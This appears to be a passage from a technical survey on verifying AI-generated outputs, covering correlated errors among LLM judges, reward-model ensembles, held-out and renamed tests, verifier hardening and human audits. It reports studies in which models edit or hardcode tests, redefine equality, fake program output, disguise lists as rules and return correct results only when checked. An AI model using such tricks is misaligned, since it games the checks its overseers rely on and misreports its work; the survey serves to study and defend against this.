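If all wrong answers had the same *α*, *m*ₖ would shrink by the same factor at every gate. When *α* varies, the early gates remove the easily caught errors, so most errors that reach the later gates have a high chance of passing.

Han gives an example in which half the answers are correct, a gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

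| Gates | Correct answers among those released, if gates err independently | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If the five gates were independent, they would catch 99.8% of wrong answers. Under the note's formulas they catch 95.3%, so about 20 times as many wrong answers get through. The first gate accepts 30% of the wrong answers, the second accepts 51% of those that are left, and the fifth accepts 74% of those that reach it. In the running example, the same model leaves 80 errors after one gate, then 35, 20, 13 and 9 as more gates are added. With independent gates, fewer than one error would be left after four.

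If some errors pass every gate, adding gates can't raise reliability above a certain limit. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that no gate catches. Then *m*ₖ is at least *d*, and reliability is at most *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If no gate catches 40 of the 400 wrong outputs in the running example, those 40 will be released with the 600 correct outputs however many gates are added, so reliability can't exceed 93.75%.

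Adding gates can lower reliability, because real gates also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a gate accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability peaks at 78.7% after five gates and falls to 62.3% after twenty, because correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that nearly always pass. In a pipeline that retries after each rejection, false rejections not only take up time, which Han allows for, but also raise the share of errors, because they lower *c* in the earlier formula *h*/(*c* + *h*) and leave *h* unchanged.

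The theory comes from an unreviewed note by a single author who tested it only on synthetic data, so its numbers are only illustrative. It also assumes that each error has the same probability of passing every check, which fits repeated runs of one model better than a chain of different checkers, a limitation acknowledged in the note. Its main prediction is more reliable because it requires only that some errors are harder to catch than others.

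### How often models share mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. If *n* judges have an average error correlation *ρ*, the panel is worth

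effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72.0%. Its best member reached 71.8% alone, though identifying that member requires labels.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A pipeline that flagged every disagreement would have caught 251 of the majority's 280 errors but flagged about two-thirds of the pairs. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. They chose the same wrong label for 29 of these and different wrong labels for the other 22, which the pipeline would have flagged.

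Many of these pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority isn't always clearly wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Most of Kohli's judges are now well behind the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checkers gives a similar result. If each is wrong 8% of the time, both are wrong 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736 ≈ 4.8% of the time, about 7.4 times the 0.64% expected from independent judges. The correlation is uncertain because the judges made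 few errors, and its interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

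Effective votes don't measure accuracy. The three newer judges were worth 1.4 effective votes and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while the mixed panel of eleven was worth 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time. The effective vote count is more useful for deciding how much confidence to place in the judges' agreement. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one set of answers is better than another, using ten judges and 100 pairs of answers. One test treated each of the 1,000 votes as a separate observation, and the other treated each pair as one observation. On one type of question, the test that counted every vote found a significant difference in 28% of the samples where the other test did not.

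The finding that better models share more errors has held up over several generations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, weaker models got too much credit because mistakes they shared with the marking model counted as correct.

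For a pipeline that compares answers, the most useful number is how often a comparison would miss an error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure close to this. Each model answers a question five times, giving 25 pairings between two models. The measure is the number of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one was wrong. If 10 pairings contain an error and the answers match in 4 of them, comparing answers would miss 40% of the 10.

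Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails, as the earlier coin-toss example showed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same problem in real data. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No vote can select the right answer when no model has given it. On 79 science questions, at least one model was always correct when the questions were multiple choice, but all the models failed on 10 of them when they had to write their own answers. Some of those failures would still appear as disagreement, since free answers can be wrong in many ways, but accept-or-reject judges who are all wrong would all give the same verdict.

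### Averaging several reward models

Researchers had earlier found the same problem in reward models, which score outputs during training. If a generator learns to exploit one reward model's mistakes, averaging several models might help, because the others may not make the same mistakes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of reward models, using a larger model in place of human preferences. They fine-tuned several copies of a pretrained model as reward models and combined their scores cautiously, which reduced exploitation of the reward models' errors and improved the results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles help more when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even the better ensembles left some exploits, because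 all their members made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this by splitting each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. If the parts are independent and there are *J* judges,

variance of the average error = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part) / *J*.

Adding judges to a panel reduces the error that comes from individual judges but not the error they all share. Judges disagree only because of their individual errors, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

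Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to determine their shared error. Suppose three judges all score an answer 8 out of 10. Its true quality may be 8, with no shared error, or 5, with a shared error of 3. The scores and their spread are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

When a pipeline picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, it tends to pick one whose score contains a large error shared by the reward models. Afrin and Shihab tested this on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions each and a weak generator that was right 3% of the time. About 37% of the test problems had a correct candidate, but averaging the scores of five reward models selected one for only 10%. Using five reward models instead of one raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points and reduced score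 inflation. More elaborate ways of weighting the models did no better than the plain average on this small test.

### What makes checkers fail differently

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to create another checker, but Kohli's measurements don't support Aksu's claim that a different prompt or random seed can make a judge independent. New wording, reversed answer labels and more random sampling left Kohli's panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

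The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families make more independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of data labelling for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel the gap was much smaller, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three Gemini models were. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore a reasonable precaution, but developers can't assume that it makes errors independent.

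In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models produced more independence, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, so as checkers they would raise many false alarms. When models are about equally good, diversity seems to help without this drawback. In Chen's comparison, votes by three different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than votes among three answers from the single best model. The gain shrank to 2 points on harder mathematics and was no longer statistically significant.

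Giving checkers new evidence had the largest effect. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number or a name in each of a set of true factual claims, then had three small models judge the claims from memory. The models' false acceptances had correlations of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. All three accepted the same false claim 3.13 times as often as independent judges would when a number was changed, and 18.13 times as often when a name was changed. When the models also received a trusted reference text for each claim, they never all accepted a false one.

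This was a best case, because the references were correct by construction. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search to find references, the panel still accepted fewer false claims but also accepted fewer true ones. An error in a shared reference can also mislead every checker that reads it.

Tools can also supply different evidence, as Miri did for the Rust port of Bun. A third model would probably have added less, because it would have read the code in much the same way as the models that wrote and reviewed the port.

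### Errors that every checker accepts

A panel with fixed members and a fixed rule for combining their verdicts is itself a verifier, and its blind spot includes the errors that all its members accept. The three limits on what a verifier's log can reveal therefore also apply to the panel's log. Zhou and Lin point out that a unanimous false acceptance produces no disagreement, so sending disagreements to a person doesn't help with these errors.

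The panel's log isn't enough to determine how large this blind spot is. Suppose the verifier and the second checker in the running example each accept 650 of the 1,000 outputs, and both accept the same 577. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3 on wrong outputs and are independent on correct ones, those 577 consist of 542 correct outputs and 35 errors. The checkers might instead err independently on wrong outputs but tend to reject the same correct ones, with a correlation of 0.67. The 577 would then consist of 561 correct outputs and 16 errors, with every count in the log unchanged.

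Aksu suggests watching for a sudden rise in unanimous acceptance while correctness falls, as a sign that the generator has learned to satisfy the checkers. Evidence that correctness is falling is necessary because unanimous acceptance also rises when the generator improves.

Measuring the relevant correlation requires outputs known to be wrong. Han's procedure starts by collecting the generator's errors from a set with known answers, although Han claims that accept-and-reject logs alone are enough. The procedure then runs the verifier at least twice on each error, which is enough to estimate the correlation. Estimating the ceiling takes far more verdicts, because with only a few, an error that passes 97% of the time looks much like one that always passes. In Han's synthetic test, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish a ceiling of 91% from one of 100%, while fifty could.

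With two different checkers, developers can skip the correlation and directly measure how many of the verifier's accepted errors the second checker also accepts. They collect accepted errors from audits, run the second checker on them without revealing the labels, and count how many it accepts. The audit of 65 outputs described earlier would typically supply 8 errors. If the second checker accepts 4 of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 22% to 78%. If it were run on all 80 errors and accepted 35, the interval would be 33% to 55%.

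Developers who lack enough real errors can plant some, as Zhou and Lin did with their corrupted claims. Like the errors planted to test reviewers, these should resemble the ones the generator makes, because a rate measured on changed dates may not hold for flawed reasoning.

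## Held-out tests and hiding the verifier's internals

A held-out test can catch errors that every checker in the pipeline accepts, as long as nobody uses its results to train the generator or to choose among its outputs. Hiding other parts of the verifier can also make its errors harder to exploit, but each verdict reveals some information about them, so the protection is temporary.

### What developers can hide

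| Hidden part | What the generator can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Write code for those particular inputs or copy the expected answers | Guess what a typical test checks |
| The verifier's code | Look up which requirements go unchecked | Find them by trial and error |
| The weights of a scoring model | Calculate which small changes raise the score fastest | Submit many versions and compare their scores |
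| Scores | Tell which of two rejected attempts came closer | Learn from the final verdict |
| The random choice of check | Prepare for the one check it will face | Prepare for the most likely ones |

A model trained with RLVR can learn from its rewards what the verifier accepts, even if its prompt and files don't include the verifier's code.

### Held-out suites

The easiest way to make a held-out suite is to write more tests than the pipeline needs and set some aside at random. This exposes programs that handle only the visible inputs. But an author who forgot about empty inputs will have left them out of both sets, so it's better if a second person writes the held-out tests from the original request. Held-out tests can also check different things from the visible ones. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions SpecBench,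 a coding benchmark whose visible tests check features one at a time while its held-out tests check combinations of them.

In the running example, suppose a held-out suite catches half of the 80 accepted errors and wrongly fails 2% of the 570 correct outputs. It flags about 51 of the 650 accepted outputs, and 40 of those are wrong. The other 599 still contain 40 errors, or 6.7%. If the pipeline reworks the 51 until they pass, the suite becomes part of the gate.

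In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what happens when coding agents lose access to the tests. They altered the tests of existing benchmark tasks to contradict the task description, for example by expecting 3 where the description implies 2, and told the models to follow the description. A model could therefore pass these tests only by cheating. On one set of tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. Some models edited the tests, some wrote code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value, and some redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

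Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. The design partly guarantees this, because a model is unlikely to guess that a hidden test expects a wrong answer. Hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, where tests help an honest agent understand what the code should do. Read-only access restored those scores and stopped models from changing the tests, which had been Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but they could still read the expected values and write code to match. The rates are dated because they come from 2025 models, but visible tests still help both honest and cheating agents. A pipeline can give the agent read-only tests to work with and judge the result on hidden ones.

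### Altered copies of a problem

Another kind of held-out test changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must give a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks whether the rule produces the correct labels for the listed trains. A model can pass this check by naming the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule.

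Helff and colleagues therefore tested each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which only the names of the trains and cars had changed. A real rule still gives the right labels on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't.

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, and the researchers counted the answers that passed on the original and failed on the copy. GPT-5 gave 4 such answers and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. More than 90% of these shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. In some answers, the list of names was written to look like a rule, so a reader skimming the output could miss it.

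None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took the shortcut, and they conclude that it is specific to RLVR. The counts support this less firmly than it seems. The researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, which are known to have had RLVR training, took no shortcuts either. (The third, a version with longer RLVR training, took 13.)

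A controlled training run gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, rewarding one for passing the original puzzle and the other for passing the renamed copy. Halfway through the 500 steps, the model rewarded on the originals began to score better on them than on renamed copies, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The model rewarded on renamed copies never developed a gap. The renamed puzzle was part of that model's gate, so it was no longer a held-out test, but it still worked as a check because a list of names is useless if the model can't predict the new ones.

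Renaming only catches answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes both the original and renamed versions, even if the intended rule was about red cars. To catch that mistake, a tester has to try the rule on new trains. For other tasks, a tester can change the problem in a way that has a known effect on the answer, for example by doubling every price on an invoice and checking that the total doubles.

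### A check that needs a secret

Most of the time, nobody can say how much protection secrecy gives. For one problem, checking a matrix product, there is an exact answer.

Suppose a program outputs *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check. The checker draws a vector **x** whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, calculates *A*(*B***x**) and *C***x**, and rejects *C* if they differ. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications.

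A correct product always passes. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one non-zero entry, say *d* in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of the vector *D***x** is then

*d* × *x*ⱼ + (a sum that does not involve *x*ⱼ).

Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of *x*ⱼ makes the total zero. A check with a random vector therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent checks all miss it with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

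All of this assumes that the program fixes *C* before it can know **x**. If it knows that the first two entries of **x** will both be 1, it can add 5, or 5 million, to the first number in a row of *C* and subtract the same amount from the second without changing *C***x**.

Alpay and Başaran measured how large an error an attacker can hide by knowing the check's random vectors. They published the random seed that generates their vectors so that readers could repeat their hardware checks offline. Their vectors contain normally distributed numbers instead of 0s and 1s, and the check allows for rounding error. Without the seed, an attacker could hide an error of at most 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision. Using the seed, they built a product that was wrong by 50%, measured by the overall size of the matrix, and the check accepted it. When four devices all had the same corrupted product, comparing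 them didn't reveal the error, and the check accepted all four copies.

Their repair computes the vector from a hash of the claimed product. Readers can still repeat the check, but any change to the product also changes the vector. The measured discrepancy rose from 0.0002 to 0.64, and the check rejected all four copies.

Cryptographers call this a Fiat–Shamir challenge. It is weaker than a real secret in one respect, because a dishonest program can also compute the vector and try wrong products until one passes. Against 20 trials with 0s and 1s, that would take about a million attempts on average, which may be feasible for small matrices, but 100 trials would make it infeasible.

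Freivalds' guarantee holds because every wrong product fails the check on at least half of the possible vectors. Few other tasks have this property. Testing a program on 300 secret random inputs has a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1% of inputs, but will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a million.

### How secrecy wears out

Freivalds' checker draws a new vector every time. A held-out suite usually stays the same, and every verdict reveals something about it.

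Suppose a hidden suite has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers submits 100 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about 500 right, some a few more and some a few fewer. The guesser reverses every answer on the lists that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote over the 100 lists. The combined list will get about 60% of the hidden questions right, though the guesser would still get only 50% on new questions. With 1,000 random lists the score rises to 79%, and with 10,000 to 99%. Rounding the scores may not help, because the guesser only needs to know whether each list scored above or below half.

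Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and a public leaderboard gives their score on hidden data. If entrants choose all *k* submissions before any score comes back, the chance that at least one score on *n* tests is off by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 1,000 tests and one submission, the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. With 100 submissions, all the scores are within 6.4 points of their true values at the same confidence. The 6.4-point bound no longer holds once entrants can use earlier scores to choose their next submission. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so it can be ten times as large after 100 submissions as after one.

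Their remedy, the Ladder, gives a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 points, nearly all of the guesser's 100 lists would get the same reply, so the guesser would have nothing to combine. A score between 0% and 100% can improve by 5 points at most 20 times, so few replies give new information, however many submissions there are.

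The table compares this with the best that any method could achieve and with a more general method from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which estimates every submission's score instead of tracking only the best one. All three formulas leave out a constant factor, so they show how fast the error grows, not its actual size.

| Method, with *n* = 1,000 tests | Growth of the error | 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
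|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for tracking the top score | (log *k* / *n*)^(1/2) | 7 points | 10 points |
| Ladder | (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) | 17 points | 21 points |
| General method | *k*^(1/5) (log *k*)^(3/5) / *n*^(2/5) | 40 points | No useful limit |

Blum and Hardt's full theorem includes the constants. For 1,000 tests and 100 submissions, with the most favourable margin, it guarantees an error below about 33 points with 95% confidence, which is too loose to be useful. With 100,000 tests, the bound falls to about 7 points, but few teams have that many tests.

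*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces another method, Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the same result on the hidden data. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst already had. It gives out information from the hidden data, with random noise added, only when they disagree. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows with the square of the size of the hidden set. For a hidden set of 1,000 tests, that is on the order of a million, so 100 queries look safe, although this estimate leaves out a constant that could reduce the number a lot.

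These limits cover the worst case, in which someone deliberately exploits the scores. In a real competition Blum and Hardt examined, the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting. People trying to build a good model don't usually submit random guesses. But a loop that changes an output after every verdict and keeps whatever scores better is much closer to the guesser's method.

### Making a held-out test last

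The theory suggests giving as little feedback as the work allows. A held-out suite can report one verdict on the whole submission instead of a result for each test, and it can release a new score only after a clear improvement. Less feedback also makes honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%.

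The number of queries also needs a limit, shared by everyone. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of tests the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. If a developer runs ten agents in parallel and they share what they learn, giving each agent 100 queries is like giving one agent ten accounts.

Submitting in fewer rounds also helps. For one of the methods Blum and Hardt discuss, the error grows with √(*r* log *k* / *n*), where *r* is the number of times new submissions can depend on earlier results. Sending 100 submissions in two batches of 50 therefore leaks much less information than sending them one by one.

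Even with these limits, a suite becomes less informative with repeated use, so its owners need new tests. Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions, uses one part of its hidden data for the public leaderboard during a competition and the rest for the final ranking. A development team can likewise hold back some tests, use them once before a release, then move them into the visible suite and write new ones. Writing new tests takes little effort if a slow but trusted program can compute the right answers, but if an expert has to work out each answer by hand, the team may only be able to produce a few dozen.

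### Hardening a verifier that attackers may read

Security engineers have long distrusted relying on a secret design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is short and random, and its owner can replace it after a leak. Freivalds' vector is a key in this sense, but a verifier's source code isn't, because it may stay the same for months and an attacker can often work out what it checks from the task description.

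Results from agents support this. Zeng and colleagues gave three AI models 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work at a command line. They told the models to pass each task without doing it, and withheld the verifier's code. The models managed this on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Another model judged which passes were cheats. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. In one attempt, the agent replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. It did not need the verifier's code, because the task description included the program's name and the resolutions.

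Ray ran a simple search against deliberately faulty verifiers, with rewards as its only feedback. Within two queries, the search found an exploit in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic answers and in 98 of 100 on structured calls to software tools. It chose from a fixed list of likely tricks, so a real model might need more queries.

Zeng and colleagues then tried to repair such verifiers automatically. Their method moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies in only the files the task is supposed to produce. Two AI agents then take turns. The "hacker" can read the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task, and the "fixer" closes any hole the hacker finds. Each fix must pass a reviewer that looks for weakened checks, the repaired verifier must still accept known good solutions, and a new agent must still be able to solve the task honestly. The cycle runs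 up to 15 times.

Both agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna for most tasks. Stronger models then attacked the results, making three attempts per task. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rates on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original verifier | Separate environment only | Fully hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with hints about known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
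| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The separate environment defeats most publicly known exploits, but it hardly slows an attacker who can read the verifier's code. Further progress depended on letting the hacker read the code too. When Zeng and colleagues withheld it from the hacker, the finished verifiers still let through 25.8% of attacks by attackers who couldn't read the code and 91.2% of attacks by those who could. Having the fixer work on one vulnerability at a time also mattered. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks and then made a single repair, under the same rules for accepting it, attackers who could read the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

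These results partly answer the objection to secrecy. Withholding the verifiers' code lowered the attack rate by less than a third for the original verifiers (from 99.3% to 69.9%) but by about four-fifths for the hardened ones (from 63.1% to 12.1%). Hardening had probably closed the holes an attacker could guess, leaving mostly ones that are hard to find without reading the code. So it makes sense to harden the verifier first, giving testers full access to its internals, and to hide those internals from the generator.

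The 12.1% may be too low for training, though, because it comes from new agents with three attempts each. A model in training gets thousands of rewarded attempts and could gradually learn what the hidden code checks. The 63.1% is a more cautious guide to what it might eventually achieve. Zeng and colleagues haven't tested this and list it as future work. Three attempts are also too few to call a task safe. Of 295 tasks that Opus 5 could exploit at first, all three attempts failed on 201 after hardening, but three attempts in a row would still fail about 6% of the time on a task where each one has a 60% chance of success.

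One of the repairs uses the same idea as Freivalds' check. The task was to speed up a program that averages the numbers in a very large array. The hacker's program returned correct results when the verifier checked them and zeros when the verifier timed it. The fixer added checks to the timed runs, but these all used the same input, so the hacker's program computed the answer once and then returned the stored copy. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run. Those inputs follow a fixed sequence, so an attacker with the code could in principle predict them. Drawing them at random would be safer.

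Hardening cost an estimated $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per task for graphics-card programs, not counting some of the calls to judges and reviewers. It can also make the verifier reject good work. Without the three safeguards on new fixes, the success rate of attacks made with access to the code fell further, to 57.5%, but the rate for honest solutions fell to 71.2%.

### Testing the verifier before use

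Developers can look for a verifier's mistakes before they connect it to a generator. One way is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray generated wrong answers of known types, such as a program that prints the expected text instead of returning it, and gave each one to a permissive verifier and a strict one. When the permissive verifier accepts an answer that the strict one rejects, a person can decide which is right.

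Ray planted bugs in the permissive verifiers, which then had false-accept rates of 83% for arithmetic, 87% for tool calls and 56% for code. Because the bugs were planted, these rates don't show how often real verifiers accept wrong answers. The effect of each repair is more informative. For code, requiring a returned value instead of printed text cut the false-accept rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero on the generated cases. For arithmetic, checking for contradictory answers made no difference, but requiring a clearly marked final answer removed most of the errors.

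Fuzzing also needs some correct answers, in different formats. Ray ran 80 faulty tool calls through an existing open-source validator, and it accepted none of them. But the validator had failed to read any of the calls, so it would probably have rejected correct ones in the same format too.

Running a verifier on a known-correct solution is a quick way to check whether it is too strict. This matters most when a language model writes the tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models often wrote test suites for short programming problems that added requirements missing from the problems, and that the suites rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions. Discarding every suite that rejected a known-correct solution lowered the false-rejection rate of the remaining suites to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites.

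In most of the discarded suites, the models had chosen good inputs but worked out the wrong expected results. When Chen and colleagues replaced those results with what a reference program returned, 3 to 11 times as many suites could be kept, and they still caught about 94% of wrong solutions. This works only if the reference program is correct.

Known-correct solutions can't reveal a verifier that is too lenient, since a suite that accepts everything accepts them too. For the weakest model in the study, 43% of the suites that survived the first filter accepted everything. Developers therefore need known-wrong solutions as well as a variety of correct ones. On one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a verifier with a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new agent's valid solution, which used an extra file.

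If a verifier gives scores instead of a pass or fail, developers can check whether it ranks outputs correctly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call this a probe audit. They studied explanations of why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action, because a program can work out exactly which facts affected the decision. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high or too low on average.

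A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50%, the same as chance, because good and bad explanations can both name the right decision. Another verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. Its selection error was 21%, and its scores were too high, because an explanation that cites every available fact always passes.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each verifier. The model learned to pad its explanations when trained against the verifier that checked only whether the facts were enough. That verifier's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.87. Training against a language model judge, which had a selection error of 9% and scored slightly low, did no measurable harm.

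In the original experiments, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low with the same selection error. In a replication, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. The amount of damage also varied widely between the two implementations, and nobody has tried this on larger models.

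Developers without an exact scoring program can still run a small probe audit with outputs that experts have ranked. Some of these outputs should use simple tricks that a generator might discover, such as padding, because an audit without padded answers can't show that the verifier prefers them.

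## Acting on the signals: routing, blocking and correcting training

A pipeline can use independent signals to decide which outputs to release, block or send to reviewers. It can also use them to change the generator's training so that it makes fewer errors that the verifier accepts. Both uses depend on human labels, so a team has to decide which outputs people should check and how to use their labels.

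### One pipeline, step by step

For the 1,000 outputs of the running example, the checks could run in this order:

1. The verifier accepts 650 outputs, 80 of them wrong.
2. A program checks the provenance records and blocks any output whose record is missing or doesn't match. As in the earlier example, this removes 20 errors and leaves 60 among 630 outputs.
3. A second checker, which uses different evidence, judges those 630. If it again catches 56% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs, it flags about 62 outputs, 34 of them wrong.
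4. Reviewers check all 62. They catch 80% of the wrong ones, or 27, and wrongly reject one or two correct ones.
5. Reviewers also check a random tenth of the 568 unflagged outputs, without knowing which outputs the second checker flagged. Those 57 outputs contain two or three errors.

| After this step | Outputs left | Errors left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 650 | 80 | 12.3% |
| Provenance check | 630 | 60 | 9.5% |
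| Review of flagged outputs | 602 | 33 | 5.5% |
| Random audit of unflagged outputs | 597 | 31 | 5.2% |

The checks that use the fewest resources run first so that people have fewer outputs to read. More generally, Aksu proposes adding whichever check is expected to improve reliability most for the resources it uses. In the simulation described earlier, the two gates that raised accuracy from 55% to 98% took about seven model calls, while a majority vote over five answers took five calls and reached only 59%. Real checkers make some of the same mistakes, so a team would have to measure these gains on its own pipeline.

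### Why the random audit has to stay

The random audit is worth keeping even though it removes only about two errors, because it is the only step that provides evidence about the 26 errors that both the verifier and the second checker accepted. Without it, the team's records would show that reviewers had found and removed 27 errors, and nothing would suggest that almost as many remained among the unflagged outputs.

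Suppose a new generator makes twice as many errors of the kind that both checkers accept. The second checker still flags 62 outputs and the reviewers still find 27 errors, but errors in the unflagged group rise from 26 to 52. Over ten batches, the random audit would find about 42 errors instead of 21.

Some methods choose more carefully which outputs people should check. *AURA* (2026), a method for auditing language models used as judges, scores each output partly on how uncertain its label is and how much it differs from outputs people have already checked. People then review the highest-scoring outputs. This may well find more errors per label than random sampling, but low-scoring outputs get no review, so nobody learns how many of them are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates audits that avoid this problem with stratified sampling, grouping outputs by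 confidence.

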